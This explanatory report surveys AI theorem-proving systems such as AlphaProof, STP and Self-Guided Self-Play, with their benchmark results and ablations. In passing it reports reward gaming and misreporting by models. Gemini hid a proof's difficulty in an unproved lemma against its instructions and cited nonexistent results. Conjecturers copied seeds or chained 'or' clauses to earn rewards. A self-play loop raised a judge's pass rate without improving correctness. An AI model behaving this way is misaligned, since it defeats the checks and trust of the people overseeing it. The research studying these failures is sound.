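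### Why half the attempts are disproofs

Like InternLM2.5-StepProver, AlphaProof looks for disproofs as well as proofs. In the main run, it tries to disprove the chosen statement half the time.

A machine-translated list contains many false statements. A prover that only looked for proofs would never settle them, and would use more search on each new attempt. Disproving a statement sets its weight to zero, so the prover stops attempting it. A disproof is also a proof of the statement's negation, so it provides training data like any other proof.

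Disproofs also help with exam questions. Many Olympiad problems ask for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and a formal statement has to include that answer before anyone can prove it. In a forum discussion opened by co-author Eric Wieser (*AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, 2025), a reader quotes the method used in 2024, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, wrote hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python programs. A system that can disprove statements can eliminate wrong candidates as well as confirm the right one.

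### Test-time reinforcement learning

Even a list of 80 million statements may have few that resemble a very hard problem and are easier to prove. Test-time reinforcement learning creates a list of such statements for a single problem:

1. A language model writes variants of the problem.
2. The prover attempts the variants and the original.
3. Lean checks the results, and the accepted proofs become training data.
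4. The prover trains on them and tries again, with more search for statements it has failed on.
5. The loop ends when it proves the original or runs out of compute.

Rute (2024), writing on the same forum, relays examples of variants that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast. A variant might ask for a proof only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. A proof of the restricted case may use the same key idea as the full proof, and training on it makes that idea more likely to come up in the next search.

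The method can train on millions of variants of one problem. Many will be irrelevant or false, but they can't add invalid proofs to the training data. The search allowance starts at 125 visits and doubles after each failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures, compared with 27 in the main run.

The table shows results by subject on two benchmarks. The first three columns are for formal-imo, a collection of IMO problems in Lean (Google, *The formal-imo benchmark*), and the last three are for PutnamBench. A TPU-day is one of Google's specialised processors running for one day.

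| Method and compute per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam algebra | Putnam analysis | Putnam number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 27.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% |
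| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |

These gains don't all come from the training, because the third row also uses 100 times as much compute as the second. Extending the trend from the first two rows roughly separates the effects of training and compute. If plain search had continued to gain as much per tenfold increase in compute, it would have solved about 60% of the IMO algebra problems at 50 TPU-days, 15% in combinatorics and 79% in number theory. Training on variants did better than these estimates in algebra and combinatorics, but worse in number theory. The estimates are probably too high, however, since gains usually shrink as fewer problems remain.

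Putnam geometry, which the table leaves out, is an exception. Its rate was 39.5% for search with 12 TPU-hours, 30.0% after training with 50 TPU-days, and 35.0% after training with 500 TPU-days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the two systems' solutions a combined 28 of 42 points, at the top of the silver-medal range and one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

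People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the result doesn't test the translator. Contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. AlphaProof ran its training loop on variants of the problems during that time.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the result took several days of computation. AlphaProof was also weaker in combinatorics, where it solved only a fifth of the IMO problems even at 500 TPU-days per problem, compared with about three quarters in algebra and number theory. One likely reason is that combinatorics problems often define new concepts, for which a library such as mathlib has few results.

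### General models with Lean feedback

By October 2026, general-purpose language models were proving more than AlphaProof, without a task-specific training loop. The system described in *h1* puts such a model in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns the errors and remaining goals after each edit. The model can also search mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. If the validation tool rejects the finished file, a language model summarises the progress so far and work continues from the same file. One successful attempt included 1,123 such summaries.

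On PutnamBench, this loop solved 670 of the 672 problems with GPT-5.5, in one run per problem. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), AlphaProof solved 56% of an earlier version of the benchmark, using about 500 TPU-days per problem. Moalla and colleagues also tested their loop on 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean. With GPT-5.6 Sol it proved 78. They list 50 for AlphaProof, while *Formal Conjectures* itself reports an average of 48.7 over ten runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with public weights, matched AlphaProof's 50 with a spending limit they estimate at under $0.30 per problem.

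AlphaProof ran without test-time reinforcement learning in this second comparison and used up to 16,000 visits per problem. The 100 statements are also easier than the collection's name suggests. Only 50 are solved research problems, while seven are textbook results and 43 are basic facts about definitions, included partly to catch mistakes in those definitions.

The next table combines scores from *Formal Conjectures* and Moalla and colleagues on the same 100 statements to show how much general models depend on the loop.

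| Model | One answer, no Lean feedback | Repeated work with Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (feedback through h1) | 22.2% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (feedback through h1) | 28.6% | 78% |

All five models were weaker than AlphaProof when they gave a single answer without feedback, but stronger than it when they received feedback. Each row compares the same model, so better training can't explain the difference between the columns. But the results in the right-hand column also took much more computation, and none of these models had the same budget to write independent answers without feedback. Some of the gain may come just from making more attempts.

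How the model receives feedback also matters. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple loop, using Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem for both. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 lets it change a few lines at a time. On 100 Putnam problems, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69. Some of that gap has little to do with mathematics, since 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped because the file imported a library that Lean couldn't find. Without its search and testing tools, h1 solved 49.

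AlphaProof gets exact feedback while solving too, because Lean runs every tactic in its search. It uses this feedback mainly to discard invalid steps and identify which goals remain. A general model can read the error message, work out in ordinary language why the approach failed, and write a different lemma. The same exact check can therefore be far more useful to a model that can reason about the results.

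### AlphaProof as a tool for other models

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called AlphaProof Nexus. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes an outline of a proof in Lean and leaves some lemmas unproved. AlphaProof then tries to settle each lemma and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Gemini can use a disproof as evidence that the outline needs to change.

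Erdős problem 125 is an example. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the corresponding set in base 4. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from A and one from B make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. In a published extract from the run, AlphaProof proved the supporting bounds but failed on the central lemma. Gemini split that lemma into smaller ones, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together. AlphaProof proved them all, and the answer is no.

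The full system also runs many attempts that build on each other's outlines. It solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it, at a few hundred dollars each. They then tried a basic loop with Gemini and Lean, but no AlphaProof, on those nine problems. It solved all nine but cost more on the hardest. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally capable, because the nine were chosen because the full system had solved them. The basic loop might also have solved some of the 344 problems that the full system missed.

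Moalla and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using h1 and the same Gemini model. On five of the problems, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. But on problem 125, all 16 of h1's attempts ended with Lean timing out. A specialised prover can still help with a particular problem even when it no longer improves the average.

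Exact feedback also protected the search from errors that Gemini kept making. In many failed runs, the best outline had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in other words, even though Gemini had been instructed not to do this. Other outlines relied on "known results" from the literature that did not exist. A reader might have missed either fault in a long proof in ordinary language, but Lean continued to list the lemma as unproved.

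### What the general models may have learned in training

The h1 results can't establish that a prover doesn't need exact labels in training as long as it has exact feedback while solving, because the developers of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol haven't published how they trained the models. They may have used millions of Lean proofs, with Lean's verdict as the reward. If so, h1 would also be evidence for the kind of training AlphaProof used, but applied to a much larger and more general model.

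The models may have seen some of the test problems too. *Formal Conjectures* notes that its basic statements often have public proofs in the same collection, which a model could have learned. But a model can recite a proof it has memorised in one answer without feedback, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 28.6% of the statements that way. Recitation alone therefore doesn't explain the result of 78, although Lean may have helped the model repair proofs it half remembered. The 2026 IMO is a better test because GPT-5.6 Sol was released before the problems were. In h1 it solved all six, at about $8 per problem. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but this result doesn't show whether the model had trained on other verified proofs.

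*Seed-Prover 1.5*, from ByteDance, gives more direct evidence about training because it measures the same model throughout. The prover can test one lemma at a time in Lean, search mathlib and run Python. Its reward is 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and −1 if it doesn't. ByteDance removed problems that the starting model solved more than three times in a set of trial attempts, and those it couldn't solve under any prompt.

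Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. It also rose on 200 Putnam problems, so the model had learned more than the proofs of its training problems. The average attempt came to use about 10 tool calls instead of 15, and about 17,000 tokens instead of 28,000. Training on exact labels therefore improved a model that already had exact feedback while solving problems. No run used less reliable labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on the labels being exact.

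The trained prover solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems (54%) on its own. The complete system reached 88% by adding a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and another that turns them into Lean outlines. The outline model's reward relied partly on a language model to judge whether an outline's lemmas made the problem easier, because Lean can check only that the outline holds together. The prover had few failures left to learn from once it solved nearly 90% of its fixed list of training problems, which limited further training.

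## Self-play Theorem Prover: a model that writes its own conjectures

When AlphaProof trains on variants of a hard problem, the language model that writes the variants stays fixed. Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) train the conjecturer, the model that writes the statements, along with the prover, so that it adapts as the prover improves. Self-play in Go produces the right difficulty automatically, but here the designers have to define what makes a statement suitable.

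### Minimo: starting from the axioms

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started Minimo with random weights, no human theorems, and only the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The same language model writes the conjectures and guides the proof search.

A model with random weights would normally write gibberish, so at each point in a statement, the program lets it choose only among continuations that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Minimo looks for proofs with Monte Carlo tree search, in a proof environment that offers a finite list of steps at every point, much like a board game.

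Minimo trains for five rounds. In each round, it writes 200 conjectures and searches for a proof of each, expanding up to 1,000 nodes of the search tree. It measures the difficulty of a proved conjecture by how improbable the proof is under the current policy. It labels a proved conjecture hard if its proof is among the least probable 10%, trivial if among the most probable 50%, and easy otherwise. The model trains on the conjectures and their labels, so the program can then prompt it for hard ones.

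At first, Minimo proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures. Unlike Polu and colleagues' prover, it also learns from failed searches, using a method called hindsight relabelling that changes the goal after the search. For example, if it conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0, the search can't prove this but may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which the program stores as a theorem with its proof. One search can yield hundreds of such theorems. Without hindsight relabelling, the conjecturer ended up writing only easy statements in all three subjects.

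Proofs of the generated conjectures became longer during training:

| Subject | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving human-written theorems it had not trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final arithmetic version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m.

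But the conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. An early one in group theory was e = e, where e is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e(g⁻¹)²)), which is hardly more informative. Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't save a theorem and use it as a lemma, so every proof starts from the axioms.

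### How STP works

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, started instead from language models already trained on a lot of mathematics, and worked in Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant. One model again writes the conjectures and proves them. To train it to write conjectures, they collected pairs of theorems from the same library file whose proofs use the same lemma. Given the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, the model learns to write the later theorem.

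STP also has a list of statements without proofs. Each round then has six steps:

1. The program picks a seed, which is a statement from the list that the prover has already proved, and a lemma used in its proof.
2. The conjecturer reads the seed, its proof and the lemma, and writes a related conjecture.
3. The prover writes K = 32 complete proofs for each conjecture and for each statement on the list that is still unproved. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so the list gets at least half of the attempts.
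4. The proof assistant checks every proof.
5. The prover trains on the correct proofs, leaving out statements that it proved in half or more of its attempts.
6. The conjecturer trains on a selection of its own conjectures.

One seed statement in the Lean run was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer used it to generate a harder statement, that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which has a similar proof.

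(In some cases the program replaces the lemma with a trivial one, which leaves the conjecturer free to go in any direction. It also prevents any one lemma from appearing in more than a tenth of the inputs.)

### Selecting among four conjectures

A conjecture can enter the conjecturer's training data only if it is "barely provable", with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, or one to eight correct proofs in 32 attempts. At least one of those proofs must use the lemma, which keeps the conjecture related to its seed. An "elegancy" filter then divides the length of the shortest correct proof by the length of the conjecture and drops the lowest fifth, to remove long, complicated statements that have short proofs.

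Here are four invented conjectures, each with at least one correct proof that uses the lemma. The lowest fifth of this round's ratios are those below 0.5.

| Conjecture | Correct proofs out of 32 | Proof length ÷ statement length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a² + b² ≥ 2ab | 31 | 1.4 | Too easy |
| B: five inequalities joined by "and" | 6 | 0.3 | Dropped by the elegancy filter |
| C: a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ abc(a + b + c) | 4 | 2.5 | Kept |
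| D: 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n | 7 | 3.1 | Kept |

A conjecture with no correct proofs would also fail, whether it was false or just too hard.

The program then gives C and D different weights. In early experiments without this step, the conjecturer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even from seeds in number theory. To correct this, the program matches each unproved statement on the list to the surviving conjecture most similar to it, as measured by the model's internal representations, and weights each conjecture in proportion to its number of matches. Suppose there are ten unproved statements, three closest to C and seven closest to D. The weights average 1, so C gets 2 × 3/10 = 0.6 and D gets 1.4, and the conjecturer learns more from D.

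Once a conjecture's weight passes 3, further votes go to the next most similar one. This keeps training stable but limits the correction. If number theory has shrunk to 1% of the surviving conjectures, reweighting can raise its share of the training weight only to about 3%.

### What the conjectures added

In Lean, STP ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 machine-translated statements. Dong and Ma compare this with 13.2% (13.1% in the conference version of their paper) for InternLM2.5-StepProver, which used expert iteration without a conjecturer.

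The conjectures don't account for all of that difference, because the two systems started from different models and searched differently. STP's starting model had already trained on proofs from several rounds of expert iteration, some of them on LeanWorkbook. For a fairer comparison, Dong and Ma ran two versions of expert iteration from the same model as STP, with about the same number of attempts. STP proved more of the list than either, even though it spent about half its attempts on conjectures.

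An Isabelle run shows why the conjectures helped. At one checkpoint, STP had proved 11.4% of the statements on the list and made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000. Only 131 attempts succeeded, about one in 19,000, so training on those proofs would have had almost no effect. At the same checkpoint, STP proved at least 47% of its conjectures at least once. The two groups differ by design, since the prover had failed on the remaining statements in every earlier round, while the conjecturer had trained on statements the prover could sometimes prove. The conjectures give STP a supply of new proofs, so it avoids the shortage that stalls training on a fixed list.

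The gains also carried over to other problems. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final Lean model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set, compared with 54.9% for a version of the same starting model that DeepSeek had trained further by reinforcement learning. STP's final model is a fresh copy of the starting model, trained on the proofs that the loop collected. When Dong and Ma left the proofs of conjectures out of this final training, the miniF2F score with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3%. The conjectures may have contributed even to the lower score, because training on them had helped the loop find the other proofs.

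### Could the loop improve indefinitely?

Dong and Ma argue that provers need an algorithm that can "self-improve indefinitely without more data", and they designed STP to meet that need. Only part of its loop is exact:

| What the program has to determine | Method | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof is valid | Proof assistant | Yes |
| Whether the proof uses the lemma | Proof assistant | Yes |
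| Whether the conjecture is difficult | Pass rate in 32 attempts | No, an estimate for the current prover |
| Whether it is elegant | Proof length ÷ statement length | No, a rule of thumb |
| Whether it is relevant | Similarity to unproved statements | No, a learned measure |

Because the checker is exact and a conjecture needs at least one valid proof to be selected, everything the conjecturer trains on is true. A less reliable checker would be especially harmful here, because a false conjecture that occasionally passed would look the same as a true one that is hard to prove. If a checker wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a hundred, independently each time, a false conjecture would have a 28% chance of getting at least one of its 32 attempted proofs accepted, and it would then almost always count as barely provable.

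The difficulty estimate is cruder. If a conjecture's true pass rate is 2%, all 32 proof attempts fail about half the time, and the program discards the conjecture as if it were false. The elegancy filter compares conjectures only with others from the same round, so if they all become more convoluted, the cutoff falls too and the filter still removes only a fifth.

A conjecture can also pass every test and be weaker than its seed. One seed in the Lean run was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The model conjectured from it that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the seed already implies that the remainder is 0.

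STP still depends on its list of statements. Every seed comes from the list, so the loop doesn't build new conjectures on ones it has already proved. Conjectures can get harder only as the conjecturer changes through training or as the prover solves harder statements on the list. The unproved part of the list also determines the weights, and much of it can't be proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the remaining LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found 13 unprovable. One bounds a sum of products by 3√2 without any limit on the numbers involved. From this sample, they estimate that the most any prover could prove is between 38.7% and 68.5% of the list.

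The results show that generated conjectures can restart progress on a list of statements after expert iteration has nearly stopped proving new ones. They don't show that this progress can continue indefinitely, since the runs lasted 48 and 58 rounds and the list contains a limited number of statements. Counting proved conjectures wouldn't show it either, because a growing collection of theorems can consist largely of close variants of one another, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing loops of this kind level off in long runs as the conjectures become needlessly complicated.

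### Conjectures with the same pass rate

A prover may fail at a conjecture nine times in ten because the algebra is tedious or because the proof needs an idea the prover rarely tries. The pass rate is the same in both cases, but the second kind of conjecture is probably more useful for training.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tests a reward meant to measure this usefulness. Training on a proof changes the prover's weights in some direction. The program computes that direction for a proof of the conjecture and for a reference proof, here the proof of the seed. The conjecturer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if both proofs would change the weights in the same direction. Only conjectures that the prover solves in some but not all attempts are eligible for the reward.

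The easiest way to match the seed's direction is to repeat the seed. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near copies, and in a separate check, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the conjecture's wording and the seed's. This reduced near copies to less than 0.5%.

The baseline reward was 1 minus the pass rate, which also favours barely provable conjectures. On a list of 3,323 theorems, training with the new reward proved as many in 93 rounds as the baseline did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But after 150 rounds the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010, and each method was run only once. The pass rate seems a reasonable, though slower, guide to which conjectures are worth training on. Rewarding conjectures only for different wording did worse than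 the pass-rate reward.

### Testing for novelty and triviality

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to write statements similar to those in 40 files of mathlib. The table shows how many statements were left after each test.

| Test | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| None | 12,289 |
| Lean can read the statement | 10,950 |
| No existing theorem or earlier conjecture proves it directly | 4,130 |
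| `aesop`, an automatic proof tactic, fails to prove it | 3,776 |

Repetition was therefore a much bigger problem than triviality, at least by these tests. Of the readable conjectures, 62% followed directly from something already in the library or the collection. But the tests are quite weak. A false conjecture can pass both tests, and so can one that follows from two known theorems in two easy steps.

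Onda and colleagues then trained a prover on 192 of the conjectures, all about one topic in topology, and later added 121 on a related topic. With 128 attempts at each of the original 192, the number of correct proofs rose from 2,285 to 5,307, but the number of conjectures proved at least once rose only from 47 to 50. Of 14 conjectures about another related concept, the prover proved nine both before and after training. Training mostly made the prover more reliable on statements it could already prove.

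How a system divides its proof attempts among statements also affects which theorems it finds. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) compares writing a statement and its proof in one step with writing the statement first and then trying to prove it up to 16 times. Suppose a model writes two statements equally often, and proves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 1%. If it gets one attempt each time it writes a statement, it finds the easy theorem 50 times as often as the hard one. If it gets up to 16 independent attempts, it finds the easy one only about seven times as often.

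The experiment used o3 without further training and gave both methods the same number of tokens. Writing the statement first produced fewer theorems, 106 per run on average compared with 328, but their proofs tended to be longer. It also rediscovered a published topology theorem that was not in the library in 5 of 20 runs, while the other method never found it.

Neither a hard proof nor a new statement has to be interesting. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, wrote a short program that generated this formula and verified it by machine:

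Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …)

Here Γ is the gamma function, φ is the golden ratio and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The first term on the left and each of the three factors in the second term equal 1, and the right-hand side is 2, so the formula is a complicated way to write 1 + 1 = 2.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to learn what makes a mathematical concept interesting. A language model wrote and revised small programs that score concepts, and a search used the scores to choose which concepts to develop. The best programs led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than earlier hand-written scores. But a discovery counted only if it was on a list of well-known concepts, so human mathematicians still determined what was interesting.

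## Self-Guided Self-Play: why conjecture writers degenerate in long training

Bailey and colleagues found that in long runs of loops like STP, a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty ends up writing statements that are hard to prove but have no other use. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third model, the guide, which reads each conjecture and scores whether it is worth proving.

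### How SGS works

All three models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters. The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 machine-translated problems, from school to undergraduate level. (A filter had already removed easy problems and ones that appeared to be false.) Each round has four steps:

1. For every target problem still unproved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes one simpler, related statement.
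2. The prover makes eight attempts at every target and every conjecture, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on the accepted proofs, leaving out problems that it solved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The guide scores each conjecture, and the conjecturer trains on a reward that includes this score.

STP's conjecturer, by contrast, starts from statements that the prover has already proved.

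The conjecturer's reward is (1 − s)·g, where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score. The first factor is set to zero if no attempt succeeded, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide rates a conjecture's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant assumptions (1) or not (0). Then

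g = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. If the complexity is 3 or 4, g is zero whatever the other ratings are. A conclusion made of several unrelated alternatives joined by "or" falls in that range.

Here are four invented conjectures for a target about the sides of a triangle. None has redundant assumptions, and none is among the easiest 30%.

| Conjecture | Proved | First factor | Relevance | Complexity | g | Reward |
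|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the target, assuming a ≥ b ≥ c | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| B: six loosely related inequalities joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: a short fact about prime numbers | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D: a stronger inequality | 0 of 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Without the guide, B and C would both earn more than A, the only provable conjecture likely to help with the target. Even with the guide, C scores 4 out of 8 just for being tidy. The formula penalizes convoluted conjectures much more than irrelevant ones, so SGS relies mainly on showing the conjecturer the target to keep its conjectures relevant.

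After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the conjectures and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they noticed. They report that the details of these instructions greatly affect what the conjecturer writes. The guide does not train during a run, so its standard stays fixed, unlike the cutoff of STP's elegancy filter.

### Results on the 3,323 targets

Bailey and colleagues first compared three ways to train a prover on the targets alone. The best was the method SGS uses for its prover, which imitates accepted proofs of problems solved in at most half of the attempts. A version of expert iteration was a close second, but stalled when it had almost no newly solved problems to train on.

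They ran SGS for more than 200 rounds and counted the targets proved at least once. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted an S-shaped curve to this count:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R₀ is the share of targets solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the point at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly it rises. SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, 7% higher than that of the best method without conjectures, and it passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

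The ceiling is an extrapolation. The best baseline solved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets, or 59.5%. SGS solved almost 10% of the remaining 1,346, or about 130. Even if SGS also solved every target the baseline did, its measured total would be only about 63%.

The 1,346 problems also make the baseline look slightly worse than it is, because they are the ones it failed to solve in one run of 4 million outputs, whereas SGS had 8 million. A second run of the baseline would probably solve a few of them by luck. Still, SGS steadily solved more of them from the start of its run.

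After 6.3 million outputs, SGS had also proved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost 100 times as large and had four attempts at each problem. This doesn't make the small model a better prover in general, because it trained on the targets throughout and its run used nearly 500 times as many outputs. The large model made about 13,000 attempts in total and did not train on these problems.

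STP initially led SGS on the same targets, but SGS overtook it after about a million outputs. A comparison that stopped earlier would have favoured STP.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Bailey and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Targets solved | What happened to the conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling 67.1% | Stayed about as long and complex as the targets |
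| No guide | Fitted ceiling 65.5% | Became long chains of "or" clauses |
| Conjecturer not trained | Less than without the guide, more than the baseline | Became too easy for the prover |
| Conjecturer not shown the targets, no guide | No better than the baseline | Stayed difficult, but didn't help with the targets |
| Prover trained with CISPO, another reinforcement learning method | Same ceiling as CISPO without conjectures | The conjecturer got too little reward to improve |

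Without the guide, the share of conjectures with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. In one example, both versions started from the same unsolved triangle problem. Late in training, SGS wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural step towards a proof by cases, while the version without the guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

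A conjecture writer can easily earn a reward for difficulty by chaining clauses with "or". A proof of "P or Q" needs to prove only one of the two, so adding a clause to a provable statement can't make it unprovable, but it gives the prover one more wrong clause to try. Suppose the prover can always prove P, but picks at random among eight clauses of which only P is true. It succeeds one time in eight on average, which gives the highest possible first factor, 0.875. The prover can learn nothing from the accepted proof except which clause to pick.

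The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is about 53 problems, and it may not be reliable. Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for SGS 100 times, each time using a random half of the data, and the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. They therefore advise caution about smaller differences. The gap is larger than that, but its own standard deviation could be as much as 1.6 points if both ceilings are equally uncertain. The test also doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. SGS's lead throughout training is better evidence for the guide, as is the change in the conjectures, which is much too large to be chance.

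Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets seems to matter more than the guide. Without the guide, the system still clearly beat the baseline, but the whole advantage disappeared when the conjecturer was also given a fixed request for any interesting theorem instead of the targets. It wrote plenty of difficult, provable statements, but training on them didn't help the prover with the targets. *GASP* identifies the same problem in self-play for programming, and also bases new questions on hard real ones.

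Leaving the conjecturer untrained avoids degeneration, because it has no reward to exploit. However, the prover soon learned to prove the kinds of statement that the fixed conjecturer wrote, so the supply of useful conjectures shrank and the system became more and more like the baseline. This doesn't show that AlphaProof would benefit from training the model that writes its variants, because the fixed conjecturer here was much weaker at writing statements. It was a small prover that at first produced a usable statement only about half the time.

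### When the prover loses its variety

The last version in the table failed because of the prover. CISPO scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem, and in these runs it quickly made the prover's attempts nearly identical. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it nearly always writes the same thing.

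Suppose a prover succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at a batch of conjectures. If it has a 25% chance on each conjecture and its attempts vary, about 90% of the conjectures will have both a success and a failure among eight attempts. If its attempts at each conjecture are all the same, it will solve a quarter of the conjectures every time and the rest never. The conjecturer gets zero reward for conjectures that are never solved and for those that are always solved, which count as too easy. It therefore learns nothing in the second case, even though the average success rate is the same.

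This happened with CISPO. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, the conjecturer stopped improving, and the ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without conjectures. With SGS's usual training method, the prover's entropy stayed stable. That method discards problems the prover already solves more than half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing proofs the prover would write anyway. The conjectures also seemed to help, because entropy fell when the prover was trained with the same method on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a varied prover makes the conjecturer's task easier, and that new conjectures keep the prover varied. They think CISPO could work with an added measure to preserve entropy.

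### Choosing problems without an exact check

Lean checked every proof in all of these versions, so the accepted proofs were as reliable in the failed runs as in the successful one. The version without the guide had more provable conjectures to train on than full SGS, yet it proved fewer targets. Lean doesn't check whether proving a statement will help with anything else. SGS relies instead on a language model's estimate and on the conjecturer's prediction of what would be useful for a target.

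Mistakes in these judgements do less harm than mistakes in checking proofs. If the guide gives a high score to a useless conjecture, the prover wastes some attempts and trains on a valid but unhelpful proof. When a model judges the answers themselves, training can reward wrong answers that the model accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play on school mathematics problems raised the share of answers that a model judge passed from about 72% to 94% without making the answers more correct.

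A problem's usefulness can also be measured by training a model on it, though this takes extra compute. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) started with mathematics problems that a small model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. A teacher model, which never saw these hard problems, wrote 64 new problems with answers. A copy of the small model trained on the new problems for ten steps, and the teacher's reward was the copy's improvement on the hard ones. Training on the resulting questions roughly quadrupled the small model's pass@1 on hard problems from one benchmark.

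Nothing checked the teacher's answers to its own questions, and the questions could help even when most of those answers were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues found that a question's structure and clarity mattered more than whether its answer was correct. The exact check applied only to the hard problems, which had known answers, so it measured the effect of the training rather than the quality of the training data.

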